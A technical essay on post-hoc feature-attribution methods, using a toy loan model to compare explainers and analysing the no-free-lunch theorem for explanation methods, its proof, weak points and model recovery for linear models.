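# The no-free-lunch theorem for explanation methods, and how to match an explainer to a model

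## What an explainer does and what fidelity means

A trained machine-learning model is a function, usually written f. It takes a list of numbers, called features, that describe a case and returns an output such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. The function may contain hundreds of decision trees or billions of adjustable weights, in which case nobody can tell from its parts why a given input led to its output. An explainer is a procedure that takes such a model, and usually one input, and returns a simpler account of the model's behaviour. The most common account is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its effect on the output.

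People mostly want explanations of single outputs. A bank that turns down an applicant has to give reasons for that refusal, and it can't get them from the model's average behaviour. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on the patient's fever or on the name of the hospital. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) describe the second scenario in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about why they wanted explanations in a recent project. Understanding patterns in their data and increasing trust were each chosen by 58.8%, while 52.9% wanted to debug a model and only 8.8% mentioned regulation.

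### Seven explainers and one loan

Take a made-up lender whose model multiplies an applicant's income by years in the current job and subtracts the square of the debt, with both sums of money in tens of thousands of dollars:

f = income × years − debt²

An applicant with an income of 4, three years in the job and a debt of 2 scores 12 − 4 = 8. Real credit models are much bigger, but this one contains an interaction, which is an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another. An extra $10,000 of income adds 3 points for this applicant and would add 10 for someone ten years in the job. Debt has a curved effect that doesn't depend on the other features. An additive model's output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature. The simplest case is a linear model, which is a plain weighted sum.

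**Plain gradients** measure how steeply the output rises or falls with each feature at the applicant's exact position. The slopes are 3 for income, 4 for years and −4 for debt. They depend on the units, so if debt were in thousands, its slope would be −0.4.

**SmoothGrad** makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. In the loan model, the slopes change at a constant rate, so this average equals the plain gradient. On a jagged model, the two can differ a lot.

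**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives 12, 12 and −8. These add up to 16, twice the actual score.

**Integrated gradients** averages the model's slope for each feature along a straight line from a reference input, here all zeros, to the applicant. It then multiplies each average by the change in that feature. The attributions of 6, 6 and −4 add up to 8, the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

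**Occlusion** removes one feature at a time and records the change in the model's output. Setting either income or years to zero makes their product zero, so occlusion assigns the full 12 to each.

**SHAP** uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features to the reference in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the model's output. Income raises the output by 12 when it is added after the years feature and by 0 when it is added before, so its SHAP value is 6. A popular version, KernelSHAP, estimates these values with a weighted regression.

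*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced **LIME**, which switches features off at random, runs the model on each altered input and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original. If an input's weight halves with each feature switched off, and the formula may include a constant, the fit gives 8, 8 and −4.

| Explainer | Income | Years in job | Debt |
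|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3 | 4 | −4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 4 | −4 |
| Gradient times input | 12 | 12 | −8 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 12 | −4 |
| SHAP | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| LIME | 8 | 8 | −4 |

None of these results is a mistake, but debt ties for the largest effect under plain gradients and comes last under five of the other procedures. The results also depend on the reference. If SHAP starts from a typical applicant (income 3, two years in the job, debt 1) instead of zeros, its attributions become 2.5, 3.5 and −3, and income drops from joint first to last. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive attribution needs such a reference, whether or not it is stated. Common choices are zeros, the population average and samples from the training data.

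LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion are model-agnostic. They use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can run on any model that returns a number. Gradient-based explainers need the model's derivatives, which aren't useful for a decision tree because its output changes in jumps. Model-specific explainers use the internal structure of one family of models. For instance, TreeSHAP computes SHAP attributions from the branches of decision trees.

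### The surrogate and its error

LIME returns a small model. In the loan case, it predicts a score of −5.3, plus 8 if income is present, plus 8 if years are present, minus 4 if debt is present. A simple model g that stands in for f is called a surrogate model, and the explainer picks it from a set G called the surrogate class, which here contains all linear formulas. The surrogate is fitted or tested on a distribution of altered inputs around the applicant, called the neighbourhood. The other explainers on the list are not described in terms of a surrogate, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that they also return the weights of a linear surrogate, each with its own neighbourhood and measure of error.

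Fidelity is how closely an explanation predicts the model's outputs on a stated neighbourhood. One way to measure it is to draw inputs z from the neighbourhood and average the squared gap (f(z) − g(z))², where a smaller average means higher fidelity. Many papers use "faithfulness" for the same thing. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that terms are used inconsistently, so that a property called robustness in one paper is called stability, or even fidelity, in another.

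The definition specifies "on a stated neighbourhood" because a surrogate can be accurate for some changes and inaccurate for others. The plain gradients can be read as a surrogate that starts at 8 and adds 3, 4 or −4 for each unit of change in a feature. If the applicant borrows another $1,000, this surrogate predicts 7.60 and the model returns 7.59. If income and years are removed, the surrogate predicts −16 and the model returns −4. LIME's surrogate is closer in that case, at −9.3, and its average squared error over the whole neighbourhood on which LIME fitted it is about 7.1, against 17.8 for the gradient surrogate. But LIME's surrogate can't make a prediction for the extra $1,000 of debt, because it only accepts features that are present or absent. Which surrogate is more faithful to the lender's model therefore can't be decided until someone specifies which changes matter.

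The 7.1 is also the best any linear formula can do on that neighbourhood, and all of it comes from the interaction. Income and years add their 12 points only when both are present, so no pair of separate numbers can reproduce the result for every combination of present and absent.

A list of attributions doesn't always come with a surrogate to test, so researchers often use a perturbation test, which alters the features that an explanation ranks high or low and measures how much the output changes. Dai and colleagues add random noise to every feature outside the top few and record the average change in the predicted probability. A large change means that the explanation missed something the model relies on. For models with readable weights, such as logistic regression, they instead count how many of the explanation's top features are also among the model's top features. These tests measure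 different things, so an explainer can pass one and fail another.

### What fidelity is not

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation, is a tempting check because people always have a sense of what ought to matter, even when they don't know the model's true reasons. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 35.3% used a quantitative measure.

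An explanation may look implausible because the model itself relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could easily have learned to use it. Anyone who rejected the explanation as implausible would have kept a bad classifier.

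Stability is a separate property, which requires that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Dai and colleagues measure it by adding a little noise to an input, explaining the noisy copies and averaging the distance between their attributions and the original ones. Stability alone is not enough, since an explainer that returned the same three numbers for every applicant would be perfectly stable but nearly useless. Subhash and colleagues note that where a model's behaviour changes quickly between neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too. Instability is worrying when explanations vary widely across similar inputs on which the model behaves much the same.

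Explanations can also vary when the input doesn't change. SHAP usually fills in "missing" features from a sample of background data, and a different sample can give different attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) tests this on four tabular datasets, including two about credit, using five random draws of 100 background cases.

 
The disagreement that came from the explainer, as opposed to the model, was greater on the larger datasets.

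### Explainers disagree, and people choose by habit

People who use explainers often run into the kind of spread shown in the loan table. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom already worked with explainers. Twenty-two of them (88%) almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results conflict. By conflict they meant different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs. They didn't count differences in the raw values, which nearly all of them thought incomparable. In one interviewee's example, a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

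The team turned these complaints into six measures of agreement and applied them to six explainers (the seven above except occlusion). The data were COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants, seven features), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants, twenty features), a collection of news sentences and a set of photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression and tree ensembles to neural networks for text and images. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On the news sentences, most pairs of explainers put fewer than one in ten of the top features in the same position. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked on patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels, had a correlation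 of 0.001.

Much of the disagreement looks systematic. On COMPAS, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. The loan table has the same pattern. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the two depend on different assumptions. *XALIGN* (2026), which concerns visual tools for comparing explanations, treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. Both points seem partly right, but a bank that has to send an applicant a single letter still has to choose one explanation.

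Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between explainers by showing pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 participants (the paper's introduction gives 24), about half from universities and half from industry. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the explainer's theory or publication date, another third concerned a match with their intuition, and 23% concerned the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their daily work. Half of those relied on personal rules of thumb (one described "data scientists picking their favorite algorithm"), 36% had no way to settle the matter, and 14%, or two people, proposed measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary heuristics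 or don't know what to do, is therefore based on twelve respondents, a small number for such a broad claim.

The 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It is small too, and they warn that people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method: 52.9% named ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, and 29.4% rigorous research behind it. Nearly a quarter said they had not known which method to choose. Feature attribution was the most popular family, and respondents used 16 techniques from it.

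Explanations sometimes disagree because they describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of different models that make the same prediction, across 20 datasets, and finds that 76.8% of the pairs differ on at least one of the three most important features. Two lenders can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and a faithful explainer should report that difference. Disagreement counts against the explainers only when they are explaining the same output of the same model.

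### Explaining any model

LIME began with the much more confident aim of explaining "the predictions of any classifier", as the subtitle of the 2016 paper puts it. Ribeiro and colleagues required an explainer to treat the model as a black box, so that people could compare rival models with one tool and keep using it for future models. They ran LIME on random forests, a support vector machine and an image network, and reported that linear explanations worked quite well for several of them.

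They also wrote that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating fidelity on the altered inputs and using the estimate to choose a surrogate class for each model and dataset, but left that to future work.

LIME can run on any model, but it doesn't necessarily serve them all equally well. If the lender's model had added income and years instead of multiplying them, the same procedure on the same neighbourhood would have left no error. Han and colleagues proved more generally in 2022 that an explanation fitted in one neighbourhood can always fail in another, by an amount that depends on how far the model is from the surrogate class. Whether one explainer can serve all models equally well therefore depends on how far the models people actually use are from that class.

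## The no-free-lunch theorem for explanation methods

The theorem that Han and colleagues proved in 2022 takes its name from 1990s results about learning and search algorithms. Learning algorithms infer a rule from examples. Search algorithms try one input after another to find the highest or lowest value of some quantity. "No free lunch" means that an algorithm that does well on some problems must do badly on others.

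### The classical theorems

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the example of a hidden rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. By the paper's count, 19¹⁶ rules, or about 288 quintillion, fit these three observations. Of these, 19¹⁵ turn 0 into 0, and the same number turn it into 7, or into any other number in the range. If every rule is equally likely, the three observations give no information about what happens to 0. Most people would guess that it stays 0, but that guess has the same 1 in 19 chance of being right as any other.

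A learner can infer more only by ruling out some rules in advance. For example, it might consider only the 361 rules that multiply the number by one constant, add another and keep the remainder after division by 19. Only one of these fits the observations, and it does map 0 to 0.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this. He counted only errors on inputs outside the training examples, since any algorithm can memorise the examples. Loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, each makes fewer of these errors than the other on equally many target rules. This holds even for cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between algorithms, in which a scientist holds back some data and picks the algorithm that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the algorithm that predicts the held-back data worst,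 does better than cross-validation on as many possible targets as it does worse.

A year later, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the same for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Averaged over all possible problems, any two search algorithms perform identically, so walking uphill is no better than walking downhill for finding the highest point. In practice, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned", in their word, with the problems it is given.

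Machine-learning researchers often cite Wolpert for the claim that no single model can be best at everything. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) argues that the theorem instead supports the conclusion that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions.

The standard reply to these theorems is that real problems are nothing like a uniform draw from all possible problems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that almost every dataset in such a draw would be patternless, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the data could reproduce it. They tested real datasets by using trained neural networks to compress the labels. On most of their tabular datasets, the labels compressed to well below the size of a plain listing, which would almost never happen with random labels. They also turned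 tables about airline delays and clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned from them. They conclude that a single learner biased towards simple rules can handle a wide range of real problems.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already addressed this kind of argument. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs and doesn't claim that the world follows it. He adds that knowing real problems aren't uniformly distributed isn't enough to determine which algorithm suits them. In the example with 19 numbers, a learner has to know that rules like "leave the number alone" are among the likely ones, not just that some rules are likelier than others. He thinks people who argue from the simplicity of data are assuming a particular distribution and then finding that some algorithms suit it. That seems right, but the compression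 results are evidence that the assumption is a good one for the datasets people care about.

Goldblum and colleagues also describe a theorem that involves no averaging. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) proved that for every learner there is some task on which it is likely to do badly but another learner does perfectly. The theorem about explainers is closer to this one.

### Explanation as local function approximation

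To prove anything about explainers in general, Han and colleagues first needed one description that covers many of them. They call it local function approximation. The explanation of an input x₀ is the surrogate with the lowest expected loss against the model on a neighbourhood:

g* = the g in G with the lowest average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over noise ξ drawn from Z

Here ℓ is the loss, meaning the measure of how far the surrogate is from the model on one altered input, and Z is the distribution of the random noise ξ that alters it. Anyone who wants to specify an explainer in these terms has four choices to make:

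- the surrogate class G, which is the set of linear models for every explainer in the table below
- the neighbourhood, which depends on the distribution Z of the noise
- the operation that combines the noise with the input, usually addition or multiplication
- the loss ℓ

The loan applicant has an income of 4, three years in the job and a debt of 2. Adding the noise (0.1, −0.2, 0.3) produces a similar applicant with 4.1, 2.8 and 2.3. Multiplying the original values by (1, 0, 1) instead produces an applicant with the same income and debt but no time in the job. So the operation alone can determine whether the surrogate has to predict the effects of small changes or of removing whole features.

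Han and colleagues accept a loss as valid only if its average is zero exactly when the surrogate and the model agree on every altered input. The squared error (f − g)² meets this condition. Their other loss, gradient matching, compares slopes instead of outputs. It adds up the squared differences between the model's slope and the surrogate's slope for each feature. Two functions with identical slopes can still differ by a constant, so this loss is valid only up to that constant.

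The table covers the seven explainers from the loan example and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds random noise to the features instead of switching them off.

| Explainer | Noise | Operation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Normal, with a spread that shrinks to zero | Addition | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Normal | Addition | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | Normal | Addition | Squared error |
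| Integrated gradients | A number between 0 and 1, all equally likely | Multiplication | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | A number just below 1 | Multiplication | Gradient matching |
| LIME | On or off for each feature, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Multiplication | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | On or off for each feature, with weights from the Shapley formula | Multiplication | Squared error |
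| Occlusion | One feature, picked at random | Multiplication | Squared error on the drop in output |

Some rows fit the definition better than others. Han and colleagues note that a surrogate that takes only "on" and "off" as inputs can't strictly approximate a model that takes any number, and LIME as originally proposed has this limitation. Occlusion's surrogate predicts how much the output drops rather than the output itself, so it can have zero loss without matching the model's output.

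Several well-known explainers don't use local function approximation. DeepLIFT, for instance, uses its own rules to pass credit backwards through a neural network. It can give different attributions to two networks that return the same output for every input, which a surrogate fitted to the outputs could not do. Results about local function approximation therefore don't automatically apply to every explanation method.

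### Deriving SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad was designed to reduce noise in gradients rather than to fit a surrogate, so its place in the table needs a short proof.

A linear surrogate has the same slopes everywhere. Write w for the list of its slopes, one per feature, and ∇f for the list of the model's slopes. Make n noisy copies of the input, x₀ + ξ₁ up to x₀ + ξₙ. The average gradient-matching loss is

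L(w) = (1/n) × the sum of ‖∇f(x₀ + ξᵢ) − w‖²

where the double bars mean "square each difference and add them up". At the lowest point of L, its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−(2/n) × the sum of (∇f(x₀ + ξᵢ) − w) = 0

Moving w to the other side gives

w = (1/n) × the sum of ∇f(x₀ + ξᵢ)

This is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is what SmoothGrad returns. In the loan model, the slope for income equals the years in the job, so three copies with 2.5, 3.2 and 3.6 years have those numbers as their slopes, and the best surrogate has the mean slope, 3.1. The mean is best because it has the lowest average squared distance to the three slopes.

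Small changes to the recipe give other methods in the table. As the noise shrinks to zero, every copy ends up at x₀ and the average becomes the plain gradient. Replacing gradient matching with squared error gives C-LIME, and for normal noise its slopes approach SmoothGrad's as the number of copies grows. If the noise multiplies the input by a number between 0 and 1, the recipe gives integrated gradients, and moving that number towards 1 gives gradient times input. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad therefore differ only in how widely they spread their noise, and the same is true of gradient times input and integrated gradients. This helps to explain why each pair agreed on the COMPAS data.

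### The theorem and its proof

The theorem depends on a quantity called the distance from the surrogate class, d(f, G). To find it, take each surrogate in G and look for its largest loss over the whole space X of possible inputs. Then choose the surrogate whose largest loss is the smallest:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over x in X of the loss of g at x)

If the model is in G, the distance is zero. Otherwise, it is the smallest worst-case error that any single surrogate in G can achieve across all inputs.

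Theorem 3 of the paper concerns an explanation g* that is fitted to the model on a neighbourhood Z₁ of x₀ and whose loss there never exceeds some small number ε. The theorem shows that there is always another neighbourhood Z₂ of x₀ on which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

The proof has four steps:

1. Keep g* fixed and search all of X for the input on which its loss is largest. Call this input x_adv, for "adversarial".
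2. Draw a straight line from x₀ to x_adv, and let Z₂ be the neighbourhood that picks points along this line with equal probability.
3. The line ends at x_adv, so the largest loss on Z₂ is the loss at x_adv, which is the largest loss of g* anywhere.
4. Since g* belongs to G, its largest loss can't be smaller than the smallest one in G, and that is d(f, G).

Step 4 establishes the result, and it follows directly from the definition of d. Neither ε nor the first neighbourhood appears in any step, so the conclusion would also hold for an explanation that fitted badly near x₀, or for a line drawn at random. The theorem therefore does not show a trade-off in which a surrogate fails far away because it fits well nearby.

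The proof also assumes that a worst input exists. If the input range is unlimited, a linear surrogate for a curved model can have arbitrarily large losses, and d is then infinite. d is useful only once someone has decided which inputs count as possible.

### A parabola and some straight lines

A model with a single feature can illustrate the theorem. Let f(x) = x², let X be the numbers from −2 to 2, let G be all straight lines, and measure loss by squared error. The input to explain is x = 1, where the model returns 1.

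Plain gradients give a slope of 2 there. Gradient matching leaves the height open, so let the surrogate agree with the model at x = 1. This makes it the tangent, g(x) = 2x − 1. Its error at any x is

x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)²

and its squared error is (x − 1)⁴. Within 0.1 of the input, that is never more than 0.0001. At x = −2 the tangent predicts −5, the model returns 4 and the squared error is 81.

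The best line over the whole range is the horizontal one at height 2. It is too low by 2 at both ends and too high by 2 in the middle, so its largest squared error is 4. To show that no line does better, let e(x) be f(x) minus the height of any line at x. Then e(−2) + e(2) − 2e(0) is always 8, because the line's terms cancel. This means |e(−2)| + |e(2)| + 2|e(0)| is at least 8, so at least one of the three errors must have size 2 or more. Therefore d(f, G) = 4.

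The theorem guarantees a neighbourhood on which the tangent's squared error reaches at least 4, and the construction in the proof gives one where it reaches 81, about twenty times the guaranteed minimum. Minimizing the worst-case error would require replacing the tangent with the horizontal line, which is off by 1 at the input it is supposed to explain.

For a flatter model, f(x) = 0.1x², the distance d falls to 0.04. The tangent at x = 1 again has its largest squared error at x = −2, but that error is only 0.81. If f is a straight line, d is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any error. A single explanation can then be right on every neighbourhood, a property that Han and colleagues call model recovery.

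### The distance says little about the area near the input

The theorem keeps one model fixed and changes the neighbourhood. The model enters the result only through d(f, G), and the theorem doesn't compare a decision tree with a neural network. It therefore doesn't support using d(f, G) to predict how well an explainer will do on a given type of model.

Fidelity on a stated neighbourhood is limited by the local approximation error, which is the lowest loss that any surrogate in the class can reach there. This error can be very different from the approximation error over the full range. In the table below, the class is again all straight lines, the range is −2 to 2, and the last column gives the lowest worst-case squared error that a line can reach within 0.1 of x = 1.

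| Model | Distance from the class | Local approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the absolute value of x | 4 | 0 |
| x² | 4 | 0.000025 |
| 2 sin(50x), with angles in radians | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1x² | 0.04 | 0.00000025 |

The first three models are equally far from the class of straight lines. A line can explain the first one perfectly near x = 1, because its only kink is at zero. No line can explain the third one at all, because its output swings from −2 to 2 and back more than once within the neighbourhood. Someone who knew only that d was 4 couldn't tell these cases apart.

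A small d is more informative than a large one. If d and the local approximation error are both measured by the largest loss, the local error can't exceed d, because the best overall surrogate can be used on every neighbourhood and its loss never exceeds d. A model close to the surrogate class can therefore have a faithful explanation everywhere, while a model far from it may or may not.

The parabola shows how a mismatch between model and surrogate lowers fidelity. Take f(x) = ax² and look at the inputs within a distance r of x₀. Write u for the change in the input, so that

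a(x₀ + u)² = ax₀² + 2ax₀u + au²

A straight line can match the first two terms exactly, leaving au², which goes from 0 at the centre to ar² at the edges. The best line approximates this remainder by the halfway value, ar²/2, so its largest error is also ar²/2. Every other line has a larger maximum error, however much data the explainer uses to fit it. The tangent touches the curve at the centre, so its largest error is ar², twice that of the best line.

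This error is proportional to a and to the square of r, so a curve ten times as sharp makes it ten times as large, and a neighbourhood ten times as wide makes it a hundred times as large. Smooth models look like parabolas at close range, so the same rule holds approximately for them, with a equal to half the second derivative, but it doesn't hold for models that jump.

The neighbourhood also affects how well a linear formula can approximate an interaction, even when the model and the surrogate class stay the same. The loan model multiplies income by years. If both change by up to 0.1 ($1,000 and about five weeks), the best linear formula is within 0.01 points of the product. If an explainer instead switches the two features on and off, every linear formula is wrong by at least 3 points on some combination.

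*GLIME* (2023), which generalises LIME to other sampling distributions, measured fidelity at different distances from the input. Fidelity peaked at a certain distance, and the peak moved when the shape of the neighbourhood changed. The paper concludes that users should choose the sampling distribution based on how far from the input they want the explanation to apply.

### Weak points

The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may not matter in practice. The tangent fails at x = −2, but this is harmless if only inputs between 0 and 2 occur. Restricting X to those inputs cuts d from 4 to 0.25 and the tangent's largest squared error from 81 to 1. In a real credit model, the worst input might be an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years in the same job.

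This objection is good but limited. Explainers and perturbation tests often use unrealistic inputs themselves. LIME's neighbourhood for the loan applicant, for example, includes someone with no income, no debt and no time in the job. An applicant may also reasonably ask about the effect of a large but realistic change, such as paying off her whole debt.

Another weakness is that the theorem concerns the largest loss, while local function approximation defines an explanation by its average loss. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) distinguishes the two and shows that the average can never exceed the largest. The average must therefore be small if the largest loss is small, but it can also be small when the largest loss is big. On the line from 1 to −2, the tangent's average squared error is 16.2, which is still above d. But if a model differed from its surrogate only in a narrow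 spike at the far end of the line, the average could be close to zero.

Averaging the error can also make a good explanation look bad. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits the fidelity error into a part from the region the explanation is anchored to and a part from everywhere else. An explanation can be accurate in its own region and still have a large overall error, so a search for the lowest overall error may miss it.

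The proof as written also has a gap. Han and colleagues claim that it applies to both discrete and continuous inputs, but the straight line in step 2 usually leaves a discrete input space. In the on/off version of the loan model, LIME's surrogate does worst when income and years are both off, where its squared error is 28.4. The line to that point passes through applicants whose income is half "on", and the surrogate doesn't accept such inputs.

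The repair is to let Z₂ put all its probability on the worst input. This is a valid distribution on any input space, and steps 3 and 4 need no changes. The average loss now equals the largest loss, which fixes the other problem too. For the on/off loan model, d is 9 and the loss at the worst point is 28.4, as the theorem requires. However, a single input, possibly far from x₀, is hardly a neighbourhood in the ordinary sense.

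The theorem's most important limit is that it applies to a fixed surrogate g*, whereas Han and colleagues draw conclusions about explanation methods. Many methods let the user set the neighbourhood and fit again. For x² on the whole interval from −2 to 1, the line that minimises the largest squared error is g(x) = −x + 0.875. Its largest squared error is about 1.27, compared with 81 for the tangent. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of refitting, because it assumes that g* stays the same.

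However, refitting changes the slope from 2 to −1, so the two explanations of the same output disagree about whether x raises or lowers it. Each has the smaller worst-case error on its own neighbourhood. For a model like 2 sin(50x), refitting on a neighbourhood of any reasonable width doesn't help. A method that can be refitted fails only where the local approximation error is high, which depends on both the model and the neighbourhood.

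Except in the special case d = 0, a surrogate always fails somewhere, so some researchers try to find out where. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) looks for a box around the input within which the surrogate stays within a set error of the model. For the tangent at x = 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, this box is the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. Finding it is much harder with many features. The paper proves that approximating the largest such box can take on the order of 185,000 model evaluations for 20 features and 155 million for 30. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) certifies a region only with high probability, using a limited number of queries to the model.

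### Comparison with the classical theorems

The theorem for explainers shares a name with Wolpert's but is a different kind of result. Wolpert shows that any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Han and colleagues show that a single explanation of a single model has at least one bad neighbourhood, without averaging over anything or comparing two explainers.

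As a result, their theorem doesn't imply that an explanation that does better on some neighbourhoods must do worse on others. For example, the tangent 2x − 1 and the lower line 2x − 3 can both serve as surrogates for x². The tangent's error at any input is (x − 1)², and the other line's is (x − 1)² + 2, so the tangent is better at every input and on every neighbourhood. This can't happen in Wolpert's setting, where an algorithm that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

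The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is closer to Han and colleagues' theorem, since both show that a bad case exists. But Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also show that another learner would have handled the bad case perfectly. Han and colleagues show nothing similar for surrogates, and every other surrogate in the class may also do badly on the neighbourhood where g* fails. With the repaired construction, a straight line can always match the model, since some line passes through any single point, but matching the model at one input is a weak result.

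Published criticism of Theorem 3 is hard to find, and the weak points above come from working through its proof. In related impossibility results, Rao proves that an explanation much simpler than its model must differ from it on some inputs, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) argues that many popular explainers reveal nothing about a model unless something is already known about it.

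As in the exchange between Goldblum and Wolpert, one can fairly object to treating the theorem as a disaster, because real users don't ask about adversarial neighbourhoods, just as real datasets aren't random. But this objection doesn't tell anyone which explainer to use. For that, somebody has to state which changes to the input matter, as in the loan example. Han and colleagues call the search for a "best" explanation futile without a specified neighbourhood. Their perturbation tests support this, since the ranking of the explainers depended on whether the tests zeroed features or added noise to them.

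## Linear models and small neural networks

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a simpler one that multiplies income by 3 and subtracts twice the debt, again in tens of thousands of dollars. With x₁ for income and x₂ for debt, the new model is

f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂

This model belongs to the class of linear surrogates, so its distance from that class is zero and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't guarantee any error. If explainers still give different explanations of it, the model's complexity can't be the reason.

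### Model recovery

Han and colleagues use this easy case as a "sanity check" on explainers. An explainer has model recovery if it returns the model itself whenever the model belongs to the surrogate class. More exactly, for a given type of noise, such as normal noise added to the features, at least one distribution of that type must lead to g* = f. The surrogate then agrees with the model on every input, even though the explainer fitted it around only one input.

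Take an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 5, whose score is 6 − 10 = −4. Plain gradients return the weights, 3 and −2. SmoothGrad returns the same numbers because the slopes don't change from one noisy copy to the next, and so does C-LIME, the version of LIME that adds noise to the features. The other explainers, with zeros as the reference, return something else:

- **Occlusion** compares the score of −4 with the score without income (−10) and without debt (6). The differences are 6 and −10.
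- **SHAP** adds the features in both orders. Income raises the score by 6 and debt lowers it by 10 in either order.
- **Integrated gradients** and **gradient times input** multiply the constant slopes by the feature values, which gives 3 × 2 and −2 × 5.
- **LIME** runs the model on all four on/off combinations and gets −4, 6, −10 and 0. The formula 6z₁ − 10z₂, where z is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", reproduces all four.

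| Explainer | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | 3 | −2 |
| LIME, SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 6 | −10 |

The explainers in the top row return the weights, and those in the bottom row return the weights multiplied by the inputs. The two groups rank the features differently, even for a model this simple.

The bottom row fails under the definition of model recovery, since reading 6 and −10 as weights gives this applicant a predicted score of 6 × 2 − 10 × 5 = −38. But 6 and −10 are correct as contributions, the amounts that income and debt add to the score compared with having neither. An applicant needs the weight of 3 to work out what another $10,000 of income would do, and the contribution of −10 to understand why her score is below zero.

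So the explainers in the two rows mostly answer different questions, but dividing each contribution by the feature's value turns the bottom row into the top one. This fails only when a feature is zero, because its contribution is then zero whatever its weight. For an applicant without debt, the explainers in the bottom row would assign 0 to debt and would not show how much a first loan would count against her.

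Han and colleagues trace the difference to the loss. In LIME's loss, the model receives the altered applicant, for example (2, 0), while the surrogate receives only the on/off pattern (1, 0). They propose giving the altered applicant to both. The surrogate must then satisfy 2w₁ = 6 and 5w₂ = −10, so it recovers the weights 3 and −2. With the same change, integrated gradients loses its final multiplication by the input, and gradient times input becomes plain gradients.

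With this change, the attributions no longer add up to the score. They sum to 3 − 2 = 1, but the score is −4. The change also doesn't help with features whose value is zero, since switching them on or off leaves the input unchanged.

### What on/off changes miss

For some models, on/off explainers lose much more than the weights. One example is f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1. The model returns sin(π) = 0 when the feature is on and sin(0) = 0 when it is off, so every on/off explainer gives the feature an attribution of 0, as if the model ignored it. But the slope at x = 1 is about −3.14, so a small change in the feature has a large effect.

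Han and colleagues give a version of this example with a sum of sine waves, one per feature. Their surrogate is also a sum of sine waves, so it could in principle recover the model. They claim that on/off explainers fail for all weights w above a threshold, nπ/x₀ for an integer n, because the output is then zero for every on/off combination. But the output is zero for every combination only when w times x₀ is an exact multiple of π.

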